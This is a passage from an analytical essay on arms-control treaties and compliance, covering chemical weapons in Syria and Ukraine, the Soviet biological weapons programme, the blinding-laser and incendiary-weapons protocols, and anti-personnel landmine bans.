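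The Ltamenah finding shows that under a total ban, the use of a weapon is also evidence of an illegal stock. The Syrian rights campaigner Fadel Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the Executive Council treated the use of sarin in 2017 as proof that Syria had not declared and destroyed its whole programme. If the treaty had let Syria keep ten tonnes, the same attack would have proved unlawful use but would not have shown whether Syria held more than its limit.

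Proof did not make Syria comply. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, but Syria did none of what the Council asked. In April 2021 the states parties suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty that *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (L'Orient Today) describes as unprecedented. The suspension had no visible effect on Assad's conduct towards the inspectors, who learned much more only after his government fell in December 2024.

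The new authorities let the inspectors in. The OPCW has information on more than 100 sites that may have played some part in the programme, beyond the 26 Assad had declared. In January 2026 Damascus handed over 34 boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May inspectors in the north and centre of the country found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta (*‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, United Nations). Russia's delegate said there that the findings needed careful checking and that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself.

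Even a government that cooperates with inspectors can lose evidence. In August 2025 chemists from the old programme told the inspectorate about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the inspectorate asked the authorities to leave them in place. Inspectors could not visit until the area was safe enough, and when they arrived on 27 January 2026 the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

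Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and in August the inspectorate verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in late November, the state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The Executive Council had restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to settle everything first, so the states parties had to make a special exception to reward its cooperation.

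Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes hit some of the sites. Money is also a limit. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that states approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that leaves most of the Syrian work to voluntary contributions, and that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

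### Ukraine and the exception for tear gas

The convention allows police to use tear gas, which it calls a riot control agent, but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. A riot control agent must cause irritation or disabling effects that soon pass, and it must not be listed in any of the convention's schedules. The ban in war rests partly on fear of escalation, because troops in a cloud of gas cannot be sure what it is. American forces had also used tear gas in Vietnam to drive soldiers out of bunkers into the open, where other weapons could kill them.

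Ukraine accuses Russia of doing the same thing with grenades, many of them dropped from drones. Three OPCW missions, reporting between November 2024 and June 2025, confirmed the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front. Two independent laboratories tested each set of samples. The missions could only identify the chemical, and Ukraine had not asked them to determine who had used it. The two countries now accuse each other, and the number of allegations keeps growing.

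The more serious accusation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot qualify as a riot control agent. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used it against Ukrainian troops. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that its use had become common, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths to chemical weapons. Russia denies the charge. The evidence behind these national findings is mostly secret, whereas the finding on CS comes from laboratories that the OPCW chose.

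Many of the known breaches involve chemicals that states may lawfully hold. Four of the seven Syrian incidents that the identification team examined involved chlorine, and the confirmed chemical in Ukraine is tear gas, which police forces everywhere keep in stock. The policing exception also has the weakest checks. States must declare their riot control agents but need not accept regular inspections of them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The inspectorate therefore cannot establish that the stocks are used only for policing. Fetter and Garwin's argument that a total ban removes the lawful activity behind which cheats can hide does not hold for tear gas.

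At least one government has stretched the policing exception in another way. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped an aerosol related to the opioid fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia treated this as law enforcement. The states parties did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such chemicals on people for policing is inconsistent with the convention.

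Exceptions cannot account for the worst breaches, however. No exception covered Syria's use of sarin or the Salisbury poisoning, and the treaty clearly banned both. Soldiers might have used tear gas in battle even without the policing exception, because it is cheap, plentiful and provokes less outrage than nerve gas. A treaty that banned police from using tear gas would also have had far fewer members than the present 193. The exception probably made small breaches more common and membership nearly universal.

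Disputes over tear gas also involve countries outside the convention. In November 2025, a group of states issued a joint statement condemning Israel, one of the four such countries, for using riot control agents in military operations against Palestinian civilians, according to *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (Foreign Ministry of Oman, 2025).

In these newer disputes the inspectorate has less authority than it had in Syria. Its power to name culprits covers Syria alone, and the states parties would have to extend it case by case. Sudan's government denies accusations that its army used chemical weapons in the civil war. Benin, Chad and Mauritania have asked Sudan for clarification, but nobody has backed a request for an investigation with enough evidence, and the inspectorate cannot begin one on its own.

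### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The text does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already forbade. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto action against itself.

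Governments accepted these weak arrangements because they thought little was at stake. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, on advice that they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection. The treaty fits the pattern of states banning weapons they do not much want, except that the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, still wanted them.

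Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of institutes and factories called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run.

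On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials confiscated hospital records and blamed the deaths on infected meat. Reports reached the West through an émigré magazine within months, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention.

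The Soviet account held up for more than a decade. Anthrax is a natural disease of livestock and occurred in the region, so an outbreak did not prove a breach. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to audiences in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible. But in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, said that military work had caused the deaths. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the victims, and in 1993 they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where each victim had been on that Monday. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip within four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Their paper appeared in November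 1994, more than fifteen years after the release.

Meselson's group estimated the escaped spores at somewhere between a few milligrams and almost a gram.

The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989, and then from his colleague Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still maintains that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

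Without a trusted investigator, a doubtful accusation can also go unresolved. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin known as yellow rain on villagers in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and others found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and identified them as bee droppings. The United States never withdrew the accusation.

### Why biology is harder to inspect

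The chemical thresholds work because a battlefield supply of gas weighs many tonnes and needs a large plant to make it. No similar threshold would work for biological weapons, because a tiny sample can be grown into a large supply. If a bacterium doubles every hour while it has food and room, one gram could in principle become about a tonne in twenty hours. A cheat can therefore keep a small vial instead of a stockpile. The Sverdlovsk release suggests that an attack also needs little material, since it was smaller than the 100 grams of nerve agent that a research laboratory may make in a year without declaring it.

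Inspectors also learn little from the equipment. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on how far a technology blends into civilian industry. The plant may also hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Steam cleaning can remove most traces of a forbidden batch. Research on vaccines and detectors requires the dangerous organism itself, and defensive work can go further. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to understand the threat. American officials called the work defensive, but an inspector who found the same object in another country would hardly have accepted that explanation.

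Inspectors can uncover a secret biological weapons programme, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors powers that no state would accept voluntarily. They found that Iraq had imported some 39 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July 1995 to producing biological agents. It admitted filling bombs and missiles with them only the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. Getting these admissions took more than four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions.

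States tried to give the biological ban inspectors. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required declarations from the most relevant laboratories, randomly chosen visits, and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. That December the treaty's review conference broke up over an American proposal to end the negotiators' mandate. Disputes over export controls had also divided the other states. Daley concludes that the protocol failed because of ordinary politics, which the nature of the technology made harder.

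The parties voluntarily exchange information about their laboratories each year, though many do not take part. In December 2022 they set up a working group to propose stronger measures, including on compliance and verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of August 2026 the convention still had no standing verification regime, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

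## Blinding lasers and incendiary weapons: two protocols of one convention

The CCW, like the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Its 1995 ban on blinding lasers (Protocol IV) and its 1980 limits on incendiary weapons (Protocol III) make a close comparison because states negotiated both in the same forum. Scharre and Lamberth cite the laser ban, along with "no gas", as a rule with a clear focal point, and judge that it has worked remarkably well so far. Armies have kept using incendiary weapons in and around towns. But the laser rule is less simple than its reputation suggests, and armies had much less use for blinding lasers than for incendiary weapons, so the contrast favours bans less than it seems to.

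### What the laser protocol prohibits

Article 1 of the United Nations *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether or not that is their only combat function. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The article covers weapons designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, but not those designed to blind someone looking through a gunsight or binoculars.

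This wording replaced a draft that prohibited lasers "primarily designed" to blind. The American delegation proposed "specifically" and explained that the ban would then cover a laser even if blinding was just one of its functions. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the negotiations, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the ICRC urged delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did. Under "primarily", an army could have kept a laser designed mainly to jam gunsights and secondarily to blind soldiers.

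The protocol bans one kind of laser weapon outright. For all other lasers on a battlefield, Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.

The ICRC had proposed a plainer rule: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." Britain and the United States objected to such language because armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. These lasers could blind people by accident, and the two governments feared that their soldiers would then face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not about potential war criminals. Most states would have accepted the broader ban, but the CCW works by consensus, so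 the few that objected could hold out for a narrower one.

Making and storing blinding lasers remains lawful. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four others argued that a ban would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. Austria's proposal that parties consult one another about compliance also lapsed, mainly for lack of time.

Many lasers are still legal, including rangefinders, target markers and dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. Some armies have deployed lasers that shoot down drones, according to Chapple's *Magic Bullet?* (Radio Free Europe, 2026). The American military has used lasers three times against drug cartel drones near the Texas border, according to *The Is U.S. Using Lasers As Part Of Its Air Defense* (International Business Times, 2026). These anti-drone lasers might blind a bystander, but they are not designed to.

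Armies are allowed to burn an enemy soldier to death with a laser. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, calls this an anomaly. It also disputes the ICRC's main reason for singling out blindness, that blinded people can hardly work or live independently. Another Just Security post calls the ICRC's view of disabled people insensitive and out of date.

### Two weapons close to sale

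In 1995 both China and the United States had a blinding laser close to the market. That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, Norinco promised that the device would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially those aiming through optical sights. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy sights, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

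In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the trouble a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch then published a report on the American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind, and much of its wording went into Article 1 of the protocol. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted laser, and states adopted the protocol eight days later.

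The cancellation is the best evidence that the campaign changed what a state did. The army wanted the weapon, and the protocol might have allowed it because the weapon's official targets were optical sights. Doswald-Beck noticed that states were following the protocol's general aim rather than its exact words. But the order to cancel came before the treaty existed, so the United States had no legal duty to give it. The Pentagon's spokesman explained that the United States had a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. The ICRC expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts it had consulted in 1991 thought other armies would catch up with the advanced ones within 20 or 30 years at most. An American general could therefore reasonably prefer that nobody had the weapon.

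Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market, though a few units may have left China. The American press reported in 2003 that North Korean troops had aimed a Chinese-made laser of this type at two American helicopters near the border with South Korea, without injuring anyone. North Korea is not a party to the CCW.

### Who would notice a breach?

Nobody had publicly established a prohibited use of a blinding laser by late 2026. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, wrote that no signatory had violated the treaty and that no state had used such a weapon in war. Human Rights Watch's claim that year that nobody had even produced one was too strong, because Norinco had one on sale. Britain also fitted the Dazzle Sight laser to warships in the early 1980s, and Doswald-Beck counts it as the only blinding laser that any military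 had deployed.

*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that the laser ban relies on the ICRC and campaign groups to watch for violations, and that use is easy to prove afterwards. The second point is probably true of large-scale use, because doctors can recognise a retina that a laser has burned, and an army could hardly hide hospital wards full of blinded soldiers. The long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Ukraine have produced no reports of blinding on that scale.

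A few eye injuries would be much weaker evidence of a breach. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the energy reaching an eye falls roughly with the square of the distance. A dazzler that is harmless at 500 metres delivers about a hundred times as much energy at 50 metres, where it may destroy the retina. The injury would be the same as one caused by a weapon designed to blind. To prove a breach of Article 1, an accuser would need the device, its design documents or a leaflet that stated its purpose as openly as Norinco's did.

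Several incidents have remained in this grey area. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of the crew of a Philippine vessel with a laser. China rejected both accusations. Neither incident took place in a war or caused permanent blindness, so neither amounts to a confirmed breach.

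### Fire from the air and fire from the ground

Protocol III covers weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people, such as napalm bombs, flamethrowers and thermite rockets. Armies may not attack civilians with them, but the general laws of war already forbid attacking civilians with any weapon. The protocol adds rules for military targets inside a "concentration of civilians", such as a town or a column of refugees. Aircraft may never attack such a target with incendiary weapons. Ground forces may do so if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions to confine the fire to the target.

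The rule for aircraft is absolute within a town, while the rule for artillery depends on judgement. The distinction made some sense in 1980, when a few bombers could burn a whole district and a few mortars could not, but incendiary weapons cause the same burns however they are delivered.

The protocol allows armies to use incendiary weapons against enemy soldiers away from civilians, whether from the air or the ground. It forbids setting fire to forests unless the trees hide soldiers or other military targets. Russian and Ukrainian troops often shelter in lines of trees, so the drone attacks that have poured burning thermite on such positions since 2024 do not in themselves breach the protocol.

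The United States joined Protocol III only in 2009, and it reserved the right to drop incendiary weapons on targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. The usual example is a biological weapons factory, because fire may destroy germs that an explosion would scatter. The reasoning is humane, but the reservation means that an otherwise absolute ban on such air strikes depends, for American aircraft, on the United States' own judgement.

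### White phosphorus

White phosphorus catches fire on contact with air, burns at around 815°C and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide their movements, mark targets and light up the ground at night. One common artillery shell bursts in the air and scatters 116 felt wedges soaked in white phosphorus over an area up to 250 metres across. Fragments can stay in a wound and burn deeper, and the phosphorus can enter the bloodstream and cause organ failure.

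Protocol III does not clearly cover these white phosphorus shells, because they are designed primarily to produce smoke or light. It also expressly excludes munitions with incidental incendiary effects, such as smoke and signalling systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not cover the shells either, since armies use white phosphorus for its heat and smoke rather than as a poison.

Soldiers can exploit the difference between what a weapon is designed for and how they use it. In Fallujah in 2004, American artillery fired white phosphorus to drive insurgents out of cover and then hit them with high explosive. Because the incendiary weapons protocol classifies a shell by its design, this use did not change the shell's status. The negotiators of the laser protocol had faced the same choice of words and had settled on "one of their combat functions". If the incendiary weapons protocol used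 that wording, it would cover a shell designed both to make smoke and to burn people, but not one designed only to make smoke.

Human Rights Watch has documented the use of white phosphorus in at least eight armed conflicts. Much of the recent evidence concerns Israel. In *Incendiary weapons recent developments and use* (2023), the organization verified videos of Israeli white phosphorus artillery shells bursting over the port of Gaza City and two rural sites on the Lebanese border in October 2023. Israel denied using white phosphorus in Gaza and has said that it uses such shells lawfully, for smoke. In *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), Human Rights Watch confirmed at least two more bursts, over homes in the Lebanese town of Yohmor on 3 March 2026. Ahmad Baydoun, a researcher at the Delft University of Technology, has recorded 286 bursts over southern Lebanon between October 2023 and May 2026,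 although Human Rights Watch has not checked those from 2023 and 2024.

In 2013 Israel's army told the country's Supreme Court that it would stop using white phosphorus in populated areas except in two narrow situations, which it described only to the judges. An outsider who sees a white phosphorus shell burst over a town therefore cannot tell whether its use falls under one of the exceptions.

### Which attacks broke the protocol?

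In many of the reported attacks, the attacker had not joined Protocol III and so could not breach it. The table covers recent cases.

| Place and date | Weapon | User | Bound by Protocol III? | Result under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson, Ukraine, 2024 | Incendiaries that small drones dropped on civilians | Russia | Yes | Breach, if the findings are right |
| Syria, up to 2024 | Incendiary rockets fired from the ground | Syrian government | No | No breach; a party would have faced the looser ground rule |
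| Upper Nile, South Sudan, March 2025 | Improvised incendiaries dropped from aircraft | South Sudan | No | No breach; a party could not have used them in villages |
| Gaza and Lebanon, 2023 to 2026 | White phosphorus shells fired by artillery | Israel | No | No breach; the definition leaves them out |

The clearest breach therefore also violates the most absolute rule. Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society statement on incendiary weapons at the UN First Committee* (2025) reported that Russian drones dropped incendiaries on civilians and civilian objects in Kherson, and that one attack destroyed two ambulances at a cancer centre. It also reported at least 58 deaths in South Sudan.

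In Syria, some attacks may have broken the protocol as well. In June 2016 Russian state television showed incendiary bombs under a Russian aircraft at its Syrian base. The treaty barred Russia, but not Syria, from dropping such bombs on a town. The two air forces flew over the same places, and Protocol III has no body that could establish which of them had dropped a given bomb. By 2023 towns in northern Syria were under fire from ground-launched incendiary Grad rockets, and Human Rights Watch said government forces were still using ground-launched incendiaries in 2024 (Common Dreams, 2024).

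An attack that complies with Protocol III may still be a crime. In *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told Turkey's Anadolu Agency that airburst white phosphorus is unlawful in populated areas because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But her argument rests on a general standard, and an army can answer it by citing a military need for smoke.

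States have discussed these gaps since 2010, after Israel's heavy use of white phosphorus in Gaza in 2008 and 2009. The parties gave Protocol III its own agenda item in 2017 and 2018, until Russia blocked the item's renewal. In November 2026 a few countries again defeated a proposal for dedicated talks. Human Rights Watch now wants states to address the subject outside the CCW, preferably by banning all weapons with incendiary effects, whatever their designers intended. Such a ban would be easier to apply, but armies would lose smoke shells they value.

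### The laser ban as a precedent

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have cited Protocol IV as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, argues that states banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and that the stigma may have restrained even states outside the protocol. It adds that the ban did not hinder useful lasers, which continued to guide weapons and became routine in eye surgery.

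Crootof replied within weeks that blinding lasers were too easy a case to prove much. The ban was narrow, and states knew exactly what they were giving up. Armies could dazzle the enemy instead, as American forces did in Iraq, and their other lasers could still blind people incidentally. In her view, bans tend to succeed when a weapon is replaceable, unlikely to upset the military balance and not yet part of the armed forces. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, but thinks the greater danger of autonomous weapons makes a ban on them more urgent. Greater danger is a reason to want a ban, but Crootof's point was about whether states would accept and keep one.

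Crootof's explanation of why states agreed is more convincing, but the ban may still have had an effect. Two countries had blinding lasers ready for sale in 1995. At the price of a rifle, the lasers would probably have spread without the ban, and they could have done great harm despite their modest value.

Earlier attempts to ban weapons in advance had mixed results. In 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration prohibited explosive bullets under 400 grams before armies had adopted them widely. The rule largely held and helped lead to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, but it applied only between signatories, so Britain remained free to use explosive bullets in its colonial wars. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles failed in the First World War, and the ban on bombing from balloons lapsed as aircraft improved. The two bans that lasted, on explosive bullets and blinding lasers, covered weapons with ready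 substitutes, which fits Crootof's argument.

A failed early rule can still help later negotiators. Lawyers who tried to restrain bombing in the 1920s built on the balloon ban, and in 1977 states agreed on detailed rules for attacks from the air. A weapon's military promise also does not always lead states to oppose a ban. Britain refused to ratify the first balloon ban, but by 1907 it supported renewing the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy.

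Timing may explain as much of the difference between Protocols III and IV as simplicity does. In the 1980s most governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction and took little interest. The ICRC tried to convey the danger with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, but Norinco's sales leaflet did as much to persuade officials that the threat was real. By then the weapon was credible, but no army yet depended on it. Incendiary weapons, by contrast, were already in wide use before 1980. Armies had burned cities in the Second World War and used napalm in Korea and Vietnam, so the states that negotiated Protocol III were bargaining over weapons that their own forces had and knew how to use.

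## Anti-personnel landmines: a technical standard and a total ban

Anti-personnel mines, like napalm, were in wide use long before governments tried to restrain them. They explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and many still work decades after the war in which they were laid. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but let armies keep using them. Many governments wanted a total ban, so Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, led negotiations outside the CCW, where no single state could block the result. In September 1997 those governments adopted the Ottawa Convention, also known as the Mine Ban Treaty.

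Within sixteen months, states wrote both graduated rules and a total ban for the same weapon, and gave neither treaty inspectors. But comparing the two is not a controlled experiment, because each state chose which treaty to join, and those that expected to need mines mostly stayed out of the ban.

### The 1996 standard

The CCW rules are in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. Armies may lay anti-personnel mines that meet certain technical standards. A plastic mine can contain so little metal that a metal detector misses it, so every anti-personnel mine must return a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron in a single lump. Manufacturers must build the metal into mines made after 1 January 1997, while armies can attach it to older mines before laying them.

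The protocol also limits how long a mine stays dangerous. At least 90% of the mines in use must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine needs a back-up that makes it inert, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet this standard, nearly all of them may be live for most of the first month, and up to 1,000 may remain intact on day 30. By day 120 the back-up must have disabled all but ten of these, so it has to work in 99 of every 100 mines that failed to destroy themselves. The ground then holds about 990 inert mines and ten live ones, and a clearance team that cannot tell them apart has to treat all 1,000 as live.

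Outsiders can hardly check these rates. To be 95% confident that a type of mine met the one-in-a-thousand limit, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 of them and find none still working, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. Counting live mines in the field would also prove little. If a type met the limit exactly, about one in twelve fields of 10,000 mines would by chance contain 15 or more live ones, rather than the expected 10.

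An army may still lay long-lived mines by hand inside a marked and fenced area, provided that soldiers watch it and clear the mines before they leave. Mines delivered by artillery, rocket or aircraft must always meet the time limits. An army that loses a minefield to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear it, and the enemy should then maintain the fence as far as it can. This exception is hard to avoid, because an army cannot maintain a fence behind enemy lines, but it suspends the protection when civilians are most likely to need it.

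States with large stocks of older mines could put off the standards for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. Belarus invoked the clause on self-destruction in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. The parties report each year on matters such as training and clearance, and promise to consult one another about disputes. In 2025 their annual conference lasted one day, after two days of expert meetings (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025).

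### The Ottawa Convention

Parties to the Ottawa Convention promise never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The definition depends on what sets the mine off. Amended Protocol II covers mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which might leave out a mine built to stop both people and vehicles. Austria declared that it read "primarily" as exempting only anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. The Ottawa Convention drops the word and spells out that exemption.

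Because the definition depends on the trigger, some weapons are legal when set off one way and illegal when set off another. The Soviet-designed MON-50 throws about 500 steel fragments in one direction. A soldier may set it off by remote command, but it is a banned mine if it is rigged to a tripwire.

Each party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, although it can ask the other parties for more time to clear. It may keep a small number of mines for training, and it reports every year on its stocks, minefields and clearance. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the party that asked can raise the matter at a meeting of the parties, which can vote to send a team of experts.

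In practice, campaigners do most of the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its sister coalition on cluster munitions (ICBL-CMC) have published a survey nearly every year since 1999. They want the ban to succeed, so their findings call for some caution, but ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists breaches by members as well as by outsiders. This amateur verification is possible because the rule is simple. A photograph of a mine's remains, with a date and place, can be enough to show that a party has broken the ban. To show a breach of Amended Protocol II, campaigners might also need to know how the mine was delivered, whether it had a working timer and whether anyone had fenced the area.

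### What the parties have done

The convention's most solid achievement is the destruction of stocks. By late 2025, 94 states had destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Amended Protocol II does not require states to destroy any. Two parties are many years past their deadlines, Greece since March 2008 and Ukraine, which inherited a vast Soviet stock, since June 2010. Ukraine has destroyed more than 3.4 million mines and still has nearly as many. Another 62 parties hold mines for training, and Bangladesh and Finland each reported more than 12,000.

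Fewer states now make anti-personnel mines, too. The campaigners list twelve states, all outside the convention, that make the mines or reserve the right to. They think only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively producing or developing them. The list does not include Ukraine, which is a party to the convention, although companies and volunteers there appear to be making mines for the front.

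Clearance has gone much more slowly. A Landmine Monitor (2025) press release reports that 31 parties have finished, but only five of them since 2014, when the parties set a goal of completing all clearance by 2025. Of the 32 parties with current deadlines, 26 have been clearing mines for twenty years or more. In 2025, thirteen parties asked for extensions by October and Senegal asked in November. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines that year, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British clearance charity MAG.

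The table lists the governments that laid new mines between mid-2024 and October 2025, according to ICBL-CMC, grouped by the rules that bind them.

| Rules that bind the state | States | Governments with reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Convention | 166 parties | Ukraine; Thailand also accuses Cambodia, which denies it |
| Amended Protocol II but not the ban | Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea, among others | Russia |
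| Neither | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria, among others | Iran, Myanmar and North Korea |

Four of the 31 states outside the convention (13%) used mines in this period, compared with about 1% of the parties, even if Thailand is right about Cambodia. Much of this gap reflects who joined, since most parties were not at war and had no use for mines. Parties that were fighting provide a fairer comparison. In ten of them, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the campaigners found that armed groups had laid mines but did not find that the governments had. This is some evidence that the ban restrains armies in wartime, although an army fighting guerrillas usually needs mines less than one facing tanks and infantry.

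Myanmar, which has joined neither treaty, has laid mines every year since the campaigners began reporting. North Korea has mined its borders with South Korea and China, and in July 2024 the South Korean military warned that monsoon rain was washing the mines out of place. Some of the mines killed or injured North Korean soldiers as they laid them.

Casualties have risen for several years. Mines and other unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the increase partly to new use, production and acquisition. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which are both outside the convention, according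 to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

These totals are a poor measure of compliance, however. They count victims of old shells and bombs as well as mines, and many of the Syrian casualties were people going home after the war. In 2024 improvised mines, made mostly by armed groups, caused more casualties than factory-made anti-personnel mines did. But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, and governments are probably responsible for part of that rise.

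### Old mines and new ones

The dispute between Thailand and Cambodia tests the idea that under a total ban, finding a single mine proves a breach. On 16 July 2025 a mine injured Thai soldiers on a patrol route near the border, and a week later another soldier lost a leg. Four days of fighting followed. Thailand said the mines were newly laid PMN-2s, a type it does not stock. Cambodia said they were old and lay on its own side of the border. Decades of war have left Cambodia heavily mined, so its explanation was possible.

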